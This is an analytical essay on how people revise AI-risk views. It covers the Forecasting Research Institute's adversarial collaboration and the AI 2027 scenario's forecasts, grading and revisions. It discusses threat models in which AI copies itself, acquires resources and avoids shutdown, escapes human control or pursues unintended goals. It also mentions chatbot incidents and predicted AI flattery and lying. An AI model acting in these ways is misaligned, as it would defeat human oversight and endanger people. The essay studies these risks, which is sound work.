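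A funder might still prefer not to know the answer, or not to have its donors know it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which won the separate $75,000, ran roughly this kind of experiment on people who disagreed about AI and published how much each side changed its views.

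## An experiment in changing minds: the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration

The experiment grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of threats to humanity and argued about them in four stages. The Institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

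After months of this, neither group had persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and disease, but the gap was much wider for AI.

The two groups often agreed about the next few years of AI, but they differed on when an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts expected it in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. It happened in 2025, so the experts' forecast was five years too late and the superforecasters' was ten. This favors the experts only slightly, because a person can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right about whether AI will kill everyone.

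Some readers thought the tournament had been a poor test. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had too little time to absorb them, since they had only a couple of months to cover those and a dozen other questions. Others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The Institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study on AI alone.

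### Eight weeks of argument

An adversarial collaboration is a joint project between people who disagree. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran one with 22 people in April and May 2023, which they described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The 11 people in the "sceptical" camp, nine superforecasters and two experts, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 in the "concerned" camp were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

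The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined such a catastrophe more narrowly than most people do, as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

Participants argued on a private forum and met someone from the other camp for a video call every two weeks. On the calls, they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators sat in on about 35 calls and stepped in on the forum when discussions turned combative. The Institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

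Open Philanthropy paid for the study and had also given the tournament a $75,000 award. Its staff recommended some of the concerned participants and some of the reading. The sceptics got extra reading on the case for worry, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and could question specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The study was therefore a better test of whether good arguments could make sceptics worry than of whether they could reassure the concerned participants.

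### How far the two camps moved

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical camp, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptical camp, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned camp, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned camp, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, and the camp's median fell by a fifth. The sceptics' arguments may not explain all of that drop, because GPT-4 had come out just before the study began, and politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful about regulation or about how people were responding. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination and a slowdown now looked more likely.

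Rosenberg and colleagues published each participant's figures, so readers can recalculate the results without those three revisions. The median returns to 25%. The person in the middle of the camp had moved from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The three revisions also account for more than two-thirds of the fall in the mean. Of the other three participants, one gave no reason and one had found that the record of humans driving related species extinct was less bleak than they had thought. The third is the clearest case of the exercise itself lowering a concerned participant's estimate. They went from 65% to 55% and said the discussions and forecasting exercises had made it seem likelier that AI could take over without wiping people out.

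Some sceptics lowered their estimates and others raised them. One doubled a tiny estimate because most other people's were higher. Another went from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about the period when AI would be gaining control over people but would not yet be clearly superior to them.

The study had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news that spring without taking part, so the split between the effects of news and argument relies on participants' own accounts. Still, argument had a small effect under any interpretation. The 2024 report was subtitled "Exploring the Potential and Pitfalls of Adversarial Collaboration". *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the peer-reviewed version in the journal *Risk Analysis*, changed the subtitle to "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration", which suits the result better.

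### What a crux is worth

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The organizers turned 33 of these into questions and asked participants to spend about ten minutes on each. They also asked for about an hour's work on each of four questions, some of which were fuller versions of the shorter ones. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if it happened.

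The organizers did not ask what estimate participants would hold if the event didn't happen. They worked it out from the rule that the possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, must average out to today's:

estimate today = (chance of yes × estimate after yes) + (chance of no × estimate after no)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her estimate to 28%. That outcome contributes 0.35 × 28, or 9.8 points, to her current 20%. The other 10.2 points must come from the 65% chance of a "no", so after a "no" her estimate should be 10.2/0.65, or 15.7%. If Alice said that a "no" would leave her at 20%, her expected estimate would be 22.8%, and she should already be at 22.8%.

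During a call, one sceptic wondered how likely the next seven years were to change their forecast. They guessed about 50%, and thought any change would almost certainly be upwards. "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low." They raised it tenfold, and later tenfold again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic", to a final 0.0001%.

The same calculation can show that a crux wouldn't change a forecaster's estimate. The notes to *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's code and data for the study, describe a forecaster who starts at 3% and would still be at 3% if the event happened. The estimate must then also be 3% if the event didn't happen, so the answer wouldn't affect this person's forecast, however important the question sounds.

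A dramatic event can be nearly as useless if it is unlikely enough. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first, but gave this only a 0.25% chance. Someone with exactly those figures would see a 399 in 400 chance that this wouldn't happen, in which case their estimate would fall only to 0.097%. A promise to reconsider after such a disaster therefore commits an organization to very little.

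To compare cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the answer would improve a person's log score on average. A log score is the logarithm of the probability someone gave to what actually happened, so it punishes confident mistakes heavily. If *p* is the estimate today and *q* the estimate after an answer, the expected improvement from that answer is

*q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

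For Alice, using logarithms to base 10, this is 0.00797 after a "yes" and 0.00268 after a "no". The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is about 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217, so her crux scores about 2% of that, roughly as good as the concerned camp's best questions.

Participants did better with the question that suited each of them best. For the median concerned participant, that question was about 5% as useful as knowing the outcome for certain, and for the median sceptic, about 10%. Under the averaging rule, someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to ever being above 1%, so a low score isn't by itself a sign of stubbornness.

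### The strongest cruxes

The table shows median answers for some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median and may come from a different person, so the rows need not satisfy the averaging rule.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
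| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The median person in each camp did not expect to change their forecast of AI risk after learning how fast the economy had grown or whether a law required tests before an AI system's release, though people argue about both a great deal.

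Each camp's best question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating such a change as a sign of convincing new evidence, rather than planning to follow their peers. That is sensible for an individual but a poor safeguard for an organization, because a group that considers AI risk high and waits for alignment researchers to become less worried is relying on people who entered the field because they were worried. Most sceptics would not have changed their own views at all if those researchers had changed theirs.

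The crux that would most narrow the disagreement between the camps was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question had two versions, and one or the other was the best crux for narrowing disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

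Learning the answer would not narrow the gap by much. In the middle pair, whom the organizers called Blake and Yael, Blake was at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. A "yes" would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5% and hardly change Blake's, widening the gap to about 30 points. A "no" would narrow it to about 19. The organizers put the chance of a "yes" at 22%, a compromise between Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5%, and calculated that the gap would shrink on average by about one point, or 5%.

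Even that point depends on the compromise. With Yael's own 31.5% probability that dangerous abilities turn up, the averaging rule gives Yael's starting forecast of 22.9%, so Yael should not expect to move towards Blake. The gap shrinks on average only if dangerous abilities are less likely to turn up than Yael believes. Their disagreement was really about a forecast, and events could show which of them was closer.

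In 2026 the METR question was still open. It can resolve "yes" at any time, but a "no", which would reassure the concerned camp, cannot come before the end of 2030. The wording may also be ambiguous. In a LessWrong discussion of the study, a reader asked whether "avoiding deactivation" meant only that spare copies start up when one copy fails, or that an AI can break into secured private computing clusters, which would be far harder. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture the second, and a sceptic the first. They could then give different answers about how far a "yes" would change their minds only because they imagined different events.

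Another question was whether AI would out-forecast a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. The concerned camp gave this a 33% chance and the sceptics 19%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that, as of May 2026, AI was approaching the accuracy of the combined user forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus but was still far from that of the professionals. A win for AI would change neither camp's view of the risk much. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 26% after a win and 21% otherwise, and the median sceptic would put it at 0.2% and 0.1%.

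### Why so little moved

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main problem. In a survey at the end, each camp listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other camp had written for itself. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the concerned camp, and six of the concerned were satisfied with the sceptics. But summarizing an argument is a fairly weak test of understanding it, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks.

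The camps also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, counting only mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned camp's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected some tasks to keep needing people, robots to lag behind software, and society to respond when AI began to do harm.

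The two camps' estimates were much closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of disasters. The concerned camp gave a median of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, for extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) picked this out as one of the most thought-provoking results. The camps still differ on urgency, because a danger spread over a thousand years gives people much more time to act than one concentrated before 2100.

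The two camps also differed in ways that had little to do with AI. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned started from what had happened to other large animals when humans arrived. One concerned participant noticed that the camps were making the same kind of calculation from opposite assumptions. If extinction requires four things to go wrong, each with an even chance, the risk is about 6%, but if survival requires four things to go right, with the same odds, the risk is about 94%. Eight weeks of discussion produced hardly any evidence about which calculation was right.

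### What people expected to move them, and what did

Participants were not very good at predicting their own reactions. After ten minutes on the question about two escalating disasters, the concerned camp's median answer was that they would raise their risk estimate to 37%, but after about an hour it was 17%, below where they had started. One person would have gone to 90% and another to 6%. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet three of them changed their estimates within two months because of policy and public attention.

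This is a problem for any organization that publishes what would change its mind. Its statement may be honest but wrong, because its leaders wrote it in ten minutes or never properly pictured the event. The remedy is to spend longer on fewer questions and to compare the answers with what people do when the event happens. The organizers removed 13 sets of answers, 2% of the total, because they were logically incoherent, and an organization could check its own statement for the same fault.

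### The Institute's later panels

Rosenberg and colleagues called the project ongoing and expected to learn in 2030 which camp had been better at short-term forecasts. Someone will have to survey the tournament's superforecasters again that year to settle the question about superforecasters changing their minds. The Institute's more recent surveys report results for whole groups, so they can't show whether any of the 22 have moved since 2023.

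With METR, the Institute tried conditional questions again on 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports their predictions of how far progress would speed up, and how society would change, if AI began to automate AI research. The Institute's main project since then is a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers its first three surveys, on which experts spent a median of 44 minutes each. Asking the same people the same questions over several years records changes of mind as they happen, without relying on memory. The Institute has also accepted correction itself, revising both the report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after outside readers found an error in how it had framed one question.

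In June 2026 the panel gave new dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Panelists forecast when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Panelists also forecast when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happened by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. AI has advanced quickly since the survey, and some of these forecast dates may already be too late.

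In 2022 the superforecasters expected olympiad gold five years later than the experts did. By 2026 they expected faster progress than the experts did on both of these questions. The experts and the questions differed between the two years, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure how far anyone's views moved. But it fits what the sceptics said in 2023, that demonstrations rather than theory would change their minds. It doesn't show that superforecasters now expect a catastrophe, because the sceptics in 2023 thought powerful AI was likely and still put the risk near 0.1%.

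### Whether an organization should move less

The 22 participants were individuals, and the Institute published their views under aliases. Some of the concerned participants worked on AI safety and so had some stake in the answer, but none of them had to explain a lower risk estimate to donors or lay anyone off because of it. An organization would face those consequences, so it will probably change its estimate less than they did.

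That prediction does not excuse the organization. If a researcher and a charity with forty employees both hold an estimate of 25%, the same news should shift both estimates by the same amount. If people with nothing at stake would go from 25% to 20% and the charity stays at 25%, the five-point difference is a rough measure of the charity's lock-in.

In practice the measurement is difficult. Five of the 11 concerned participants did not change their estimates at all, so an organization that kept its estimate that spring would have done the same as nearly half of them. MIRI also became slightly more hopeful that year, but it gave no figure to compare with theirs. An organization's response to argument is a worse test of lock-in than its response to news, because even people who were free to change their minds barely did so after two months of debate.

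Academics who defend their own theories resemble founders more closely than the forecasters do, because they have reputations to lose. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Respondents rarely abandoned their original theory. The survey relies on people's accounts of themselves and their opponents. Academics also often run new experiments together, which gives them more evidence to react to than the forecasters had. Even so, the results suggest that having something to lose makes people unlikely to abandon a thesis but still allows smaller changes.

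A change of estimate may also matter less than it seems. One sceptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". An organization whose leaders agree could lower its estimate from 25% to 1% without changing its strategy. It should say so beforehand, because donors may otherwise assume that its spending depends on the estimate.

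An organization could run the easier part of the study on itself. Staff would anonymously write down their current estimate of the risk, the chance of each of ten events, and what their estimate would be if that event happened. The answers might show that staff foresaw almost no events that would change their estimates. If they did foresee some, the organization could publish those events with dates and check in a few years whether staff had changed their estimates as they said they would.

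## Forecasts registered in advance: AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has published dated predictions about AI and later graded them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think AI could escape human control within a few years. They became widely known for AI 2027, a scenario they published in April 2025. Over the next nine months they moved their dates for AGI later by two to four years, and over the ten months after that they moved them back again.

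### What the scenario put on record

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from 2025 onwards. Early in 2027 its AI takes over the company's programming, then the rest of its research, and by the end of the year it has produced superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything. The story has two endings: in one, the United States and China keep racing and the AI wipes out humanity, and in the other, a slowdown lets people keep control. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they didn't think anyone had written a good scenario that played events all the way through. They said they were aiming for accuracy rather than advocacy.

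By early 2026, fifteen of AI 2027's numerical predictions could be checked. Seven were about computing power. Others covered the leading company's revenue and market value, how much AI was speeding up research, and scores on tests such as SWE-bench Verified, in which an AI fixes real software bugs. AI 2027 also gives figures for 2026, including annualized revenue of $55 billion for the leading company and AI that makes software research 1.9 times as fast.

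The predictions made in prose were harder to grade. AI 2027 has companies updating their models "frequently", and one reader gave this between a B-minus and a B because no one had defined "frequently". AI 2027 also predicted that no real-world incident would be as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". The authors listed this as a potential counterexample, but a footnote in the original had limited the prediction to behaviour that users hadn't encouraged, and users had encouraged some of Grok's. The footnote was written before the incident, so it isn't an excuse, but it leaves unclear whether the prediction failed.

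The project's warning also depends on the claim that an AI trained by current methods would end up with goals its makers never intended and would eventually act on them. The scenario shows this happening mostly in 2027, once the AI is very capable. For 2025 it predicted only flattery and some lies in rigged demonstrations, which many people who think the risk is low would also have expected. The early grades therefore test the authors' timeline much better than their claim about AI goals.

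### Later, then earlier

At publication, 2027 was the authors' modal year for AGI, the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance, were later. The mode and median differ when a forecast has a long tail. Someone can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI is 65% likely to come later. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024, but he moved it to 2028 two months before publication, partly because of an argument Lifland was developing.

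Dates in the table are medians unless marked otherwise. The authors forecast different milestones at different times, so only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI, same definition | Lifland 2033, Kokotajlo end of 2029 |
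| November 2025 | AGI, same definition | Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | New model's date is about three to five years later than the April 2025 model's |
| January 2026 | AGI, same definition | Kokotajlo December 2030, Lifland January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder: an AI company would sooner lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to program | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
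| April 2026 | Automated coder, same definition | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder, same definition | Kokotajlo November 2027, Brendan Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: an AI company would sooner fire its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team without AI | "Likely" in 2027, according to all the authors |

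The December 2025 model gave later dates mainly because the authors had come to expect less help from AI in the years before it could do all the coding. Newspapers covered the change, and *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) said that such articles had exaggerated the change by comparing the old modal year with a new median, and that several had mistaken Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's opinion. The project wrote to each publication, and one replied, denying that anything was wrong. Coverage like this makes it harder to revise a forecast in public, even for people who want to.

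AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts earlier. The main evidence was METR's "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. He also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Getting from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate. So perhaps a third of his move from late 2029 to mid-2028 came from reducing the requirement rather than from faster progress towards it. An impressive model may be a good reason to reduce it, but outsiders can't check that judgment as they can check a time horizon.

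*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that dates "got slightly shorter" in the August revision. Before then, some of the authors had allowed for governments slowing AI down and others hadn't. From August, every date assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible.

The November revision was much larger. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Lifland's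 change was especially striking, since in August Lifland had put the even-odds date for an easier milestone in 2030.

A surprise like that can justify a large revision. Suppose someone puts 80% on a model that gave an event a 4% chance and 20% on a faster model that gave it a 40% chance. If the event happens, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the faster model from 20% to 71%. The authors treated the surprise as a failure of their model and looked for the cause, but they reached no firm conclusion.

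### Marking the 2025 predictions

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 meant that events were keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 meant that they were moving half as fast. They averaged these within categories such as computing power and revenue, then combined the categories. The overall pace was 58 to 66% of the scenario's, depending on the kind of average, and they summarized it as roughly 65%. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace.

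Treating each prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figure because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power, and they thought these were less informative than predictions about what AI could do. Their choice made the scenario look less accurate, which is some evidence that they weren't grading generously.

AI 2027's revenue forecast was close. It put the leading company's annualized revenue at $18 billion, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. OpenAI's market value reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. AI 2027 also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

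"Uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up research on AI software, had the worst score, at about 17% of the predicted pace. It also matters most to the scenario, because good programming tools lead to superintelligence within a year only if AI greatly speeds up the research. Some critics complained that the headline 65% was based mostly on measures such as test scores and data centres, which obscured the failure of the central prediction.

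The authors replied that much of the shortfall came from their starting point, because they had since decided that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they thought at the time. As a hypothetical example, suppose they had believed that AI was already making research 10% faster, and predicted 30% by the end of the year. Later they decide that the true figures were zero at the start and 10% at the end. AI has made no progress from the original starting point, but it has gained 10 points from the corrected one, half the predicted 20. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures how far AI is behind schedule, and the second measures how fast it is progressing compared with the forecast.

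Nobody had good data on uplift either. In METR's randomized trial, open-source programmers took longer on tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed, and one reader noted that individual answers published with Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. Nine months after uplift came last in the grading, the authors decided that AI's contribution to research was ahead of the scenario. AI had improved a great deal by then, but they had also switched from their own guesses and staff surveys to METR's estimate, so it is hard to know how much of the recovery came from the change in measurement.

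*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check of the scenario's earliest predictions, found that everything due by August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and described the delay as "weeks, not months". But the scenario was only five months old in August, so five months of predictions took six months to come true, which is 83% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the delay would grow to several months for an event due in 2027.

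In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its scenario again and found that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace. The authors had dropped some predictions as out of date, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had been inaccurate, and those for late-2025 computing power, which had mostly been accurate. Their largest error was now in predicting how much the public would care about AI, which they had measured with a single survey. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader replied that this impression came from the people they knew and that the survey was more trustworthy, and one of the project's members largely agreed. The authors also called the scenario's mid-2026 section on China "more of a miss", because China did not seem to have merged its AI projects into one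 national effort.

### From a pace to a date

The authors convert a pace into a date by taking the time from publication to an event in the scenario and dividing it by the pace. In the scenario, the AI finishes automating programming around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this takes 21/0.65, or about 32 months, which gives December 2027. Superintelligence arrives 33 months after publication in the scenario. At 65% of that pace it takes 51 months, which gives mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, and arrived at a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

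The forecast date depends a good deal on the choice of average. If they had used the 84% median of the individual predictions, they would have forecast that programming would be automated after 25 months, in May 2027.

The same division produces a date for any pace above zero. At 20%, the 21 months would become 105, and the date would be January 2034. So a bad grade can postpone the scenario, but it can't show that AI will never take over research, or that superintelligence won't follow if it does. The authors' method includes a step for checking whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they set no score at which they would conclude this had happened.

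The grading has had a small measurable effect. In August 2026 Kokotajlo took his date for an automated coder from the group's model and moved it one month earlier to allow for the 75% pace. The scenario had more influence as an informal yardstick. In November 2025 he explained his later dates by saying that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, and in April 2026 he and Lifland gave the February grade as one of their reasons for moving back.

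### The flaw in the timelines model

*AI 2027* came with a mathematical model to support its dates. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model in a long essay, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One version of the model extended the trend in METR's time horizons and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

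If the first doubling on a curve like that takes 5 months, the second takes 4.5 and the third 4.05, and even an endless series of doublings takes only 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50, months. AI would therefore reach any time horizon, however long, within about four years. If an AI able to replace programmers is ten doublings away, it arrives in 33 months. If it is twenty doublings away, so that today's AI is a thousand times further from the goal, it arrives in 44 months. On an ordinary exponential trend, with every doubling taking 5 months, the two cases would take 50 and 100 months.

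The answer thus depended heavily on the choice of curve and surprisingly little on how good AI was in 2025. titotal thought the authors had given weak reasons for choosing that curve. The essay also found that the code differed from the written description, and that a graph the team had shared widely did not show the model's actual output. Another blogger, nostalgebraist, argued that nothing in the model would persuade anyone who didn't already expect an explosion in AI research.

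Kokotajlo and Lifland discussed the criticisms with titotal, and critics gave them credit for it. In July, Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down. The critique is the most likely source of those corrections, so it probably accounts for part of the two-year change, which moved his forecast away from the project's premise. The project then replaced the model in December. Lifland had also set his date for "superhuman coders", a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, more than a year later than the model's output to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

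The error in the graph later complicated the grading, because the authors had in effect registered two forecasts. By early 2026, METR's time horizons had grown at 66% of the pace shown on the faulty graph but 104% of the pace in the model's central case. The authors reported both figures. If they had reported only one, they could have claimed that progress was well behind their forecast or slightly ahead of it, depending on which they chose.

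The AI 2027 website's page for bets and bounties also offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. A rival scenario, unlike a list of errors, gives readers another forecast to compare with what later happens.

The newer models still depend on judgment. In the simplest one, from August 2026, Kokotajlo guesses that AI makes coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. But METR had recently measured speeds between 1.04 and 1.2 times normal, though it thought those figures were too low. If the true figure is 1.2, the gain has to grow from 0.2 to 19, and the forecast becomes a year later, May 2029.

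Kokotajlo was struck that three separate methods gave nearly the same date. The authors admitted that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm" their existing views when they chose the inputs. They also admitted that Lifland had seen some of the simple model's results before choosing inputs. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the same people supply the guesses for all of them.

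### What changed besides the dates

On the scale of wording, estimate, strategy and thesis, the revisions were plainly changes of estimate. It's less clear that they affected anything else.

In January 2026, after nine months of moving their dates later, the authors said they still believed that AGI and superintelligence would eventually be built and might be built soon, and that people should therefore prepare. This position is reasonable, but no plausible revision to their dates would have contradicted it, since even someone with a median forecast of 2045 could hold it.

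The project publishes detailed curves for when AI will reach each milestone but has been much less precise about how dangerous that would be. When a reader asked in January how his estimate of the chance of doom had changed, Kokotajlo answered that he didn't track it closely. Governments had disappointed him, technical research had gone better than he expected, and he thought the two roughly cancelled out. He did not mention the dates. Yet by the project's own reasoning, extra time makes a good outcome more likely, so later dates should have lowered the risk at least a little. For example, if he put the risk at 60% for AGI before 2029 and 40% for AGI after that, cutting the chance of the earlier arrival from 50% to 25% would lower the total risk from 50% to 45%. Without figures like these, readers can't tell whether the delay reassured him or whether his worry no longer depended on when AGI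 would arrive.

The AI Futures Project did more policy work during 2026. In July it published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) described as a new prescription from the group behind the scenario. It published proposals for American regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. This was a change of strategy, since the team had said in 2025 that its scenario was not a recommendation. The revised dates probably didn't cause the change, because the authors were already working mainly on their next scenario in April, when their medians were still around 2028 to 2030.

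In November, Lifland and colleagues explicitly linked their policy demands to their forecast. They wrote that if a superhuman AI researcher was coming in 2027, it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI, ideally through an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. They didn't think companies were on track to align such a system, and they expected China to be able to steal the recipe for training it. They made their demands more urgent when their dates moved earlier, but had not relaxed them comparably when their dates moved later in 2025. That could be a sign of lock-in, or it could be ordinary prudence if they think a smaller risk calls for the same precautions.

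Two outsiders thought the November revision went too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's evidence was about AI speeding up AI research, while the main dispute was about what happens after that. Many people with later dates think AI will then stall because it lacks data on other kinds of work, and faster research at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also thought that more computing power for experiments could explain much of the speed-up, and called people's reactions "suspiciously asymmetric".

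### "Right, but the timing was off"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that most of the experts did little better than chance, and that those who had been wrong rarely saw this as a reason to reconsider their views. Some argued that the conditions for their prediction had never been met, or that an unforeseeable event had intervened. Specialists who had expected hardliners to retake control of the Soviet Union could say that the coup of August 1991 almost succeeded. Other experts said they had been wrong only about the date.

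Any of these defences can be true, but Tetlock was suspicious because experts used them much more after failures than after successes. Experts whose predictions had come true hardly ever volunteered that they had nearly been wrong. He had also asked some experts beforehand how much each outcome would change their confidence. Those who turned out to be wrong changed it less than they had said they would, especially those he called hedgehogs, who explained most things with one big idea.

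In 2025 the *AI 2027* forecasters kept their story but moved the year, which looked rather like the defense of being right except for the date. But the original year still hadn't arrived at the end of 2026, so the central prediction had not failed, and their medians had been later than that year from the start. They also measured the delay instead of just asserting it, which Tetlock's experts seldom did. They treated hits and misses less evenly. When public interest in AI fell short of the forecast, they questioned whether they had chosen the right survey, but they raised no such doubt about revenue, which came out slightly ahead.

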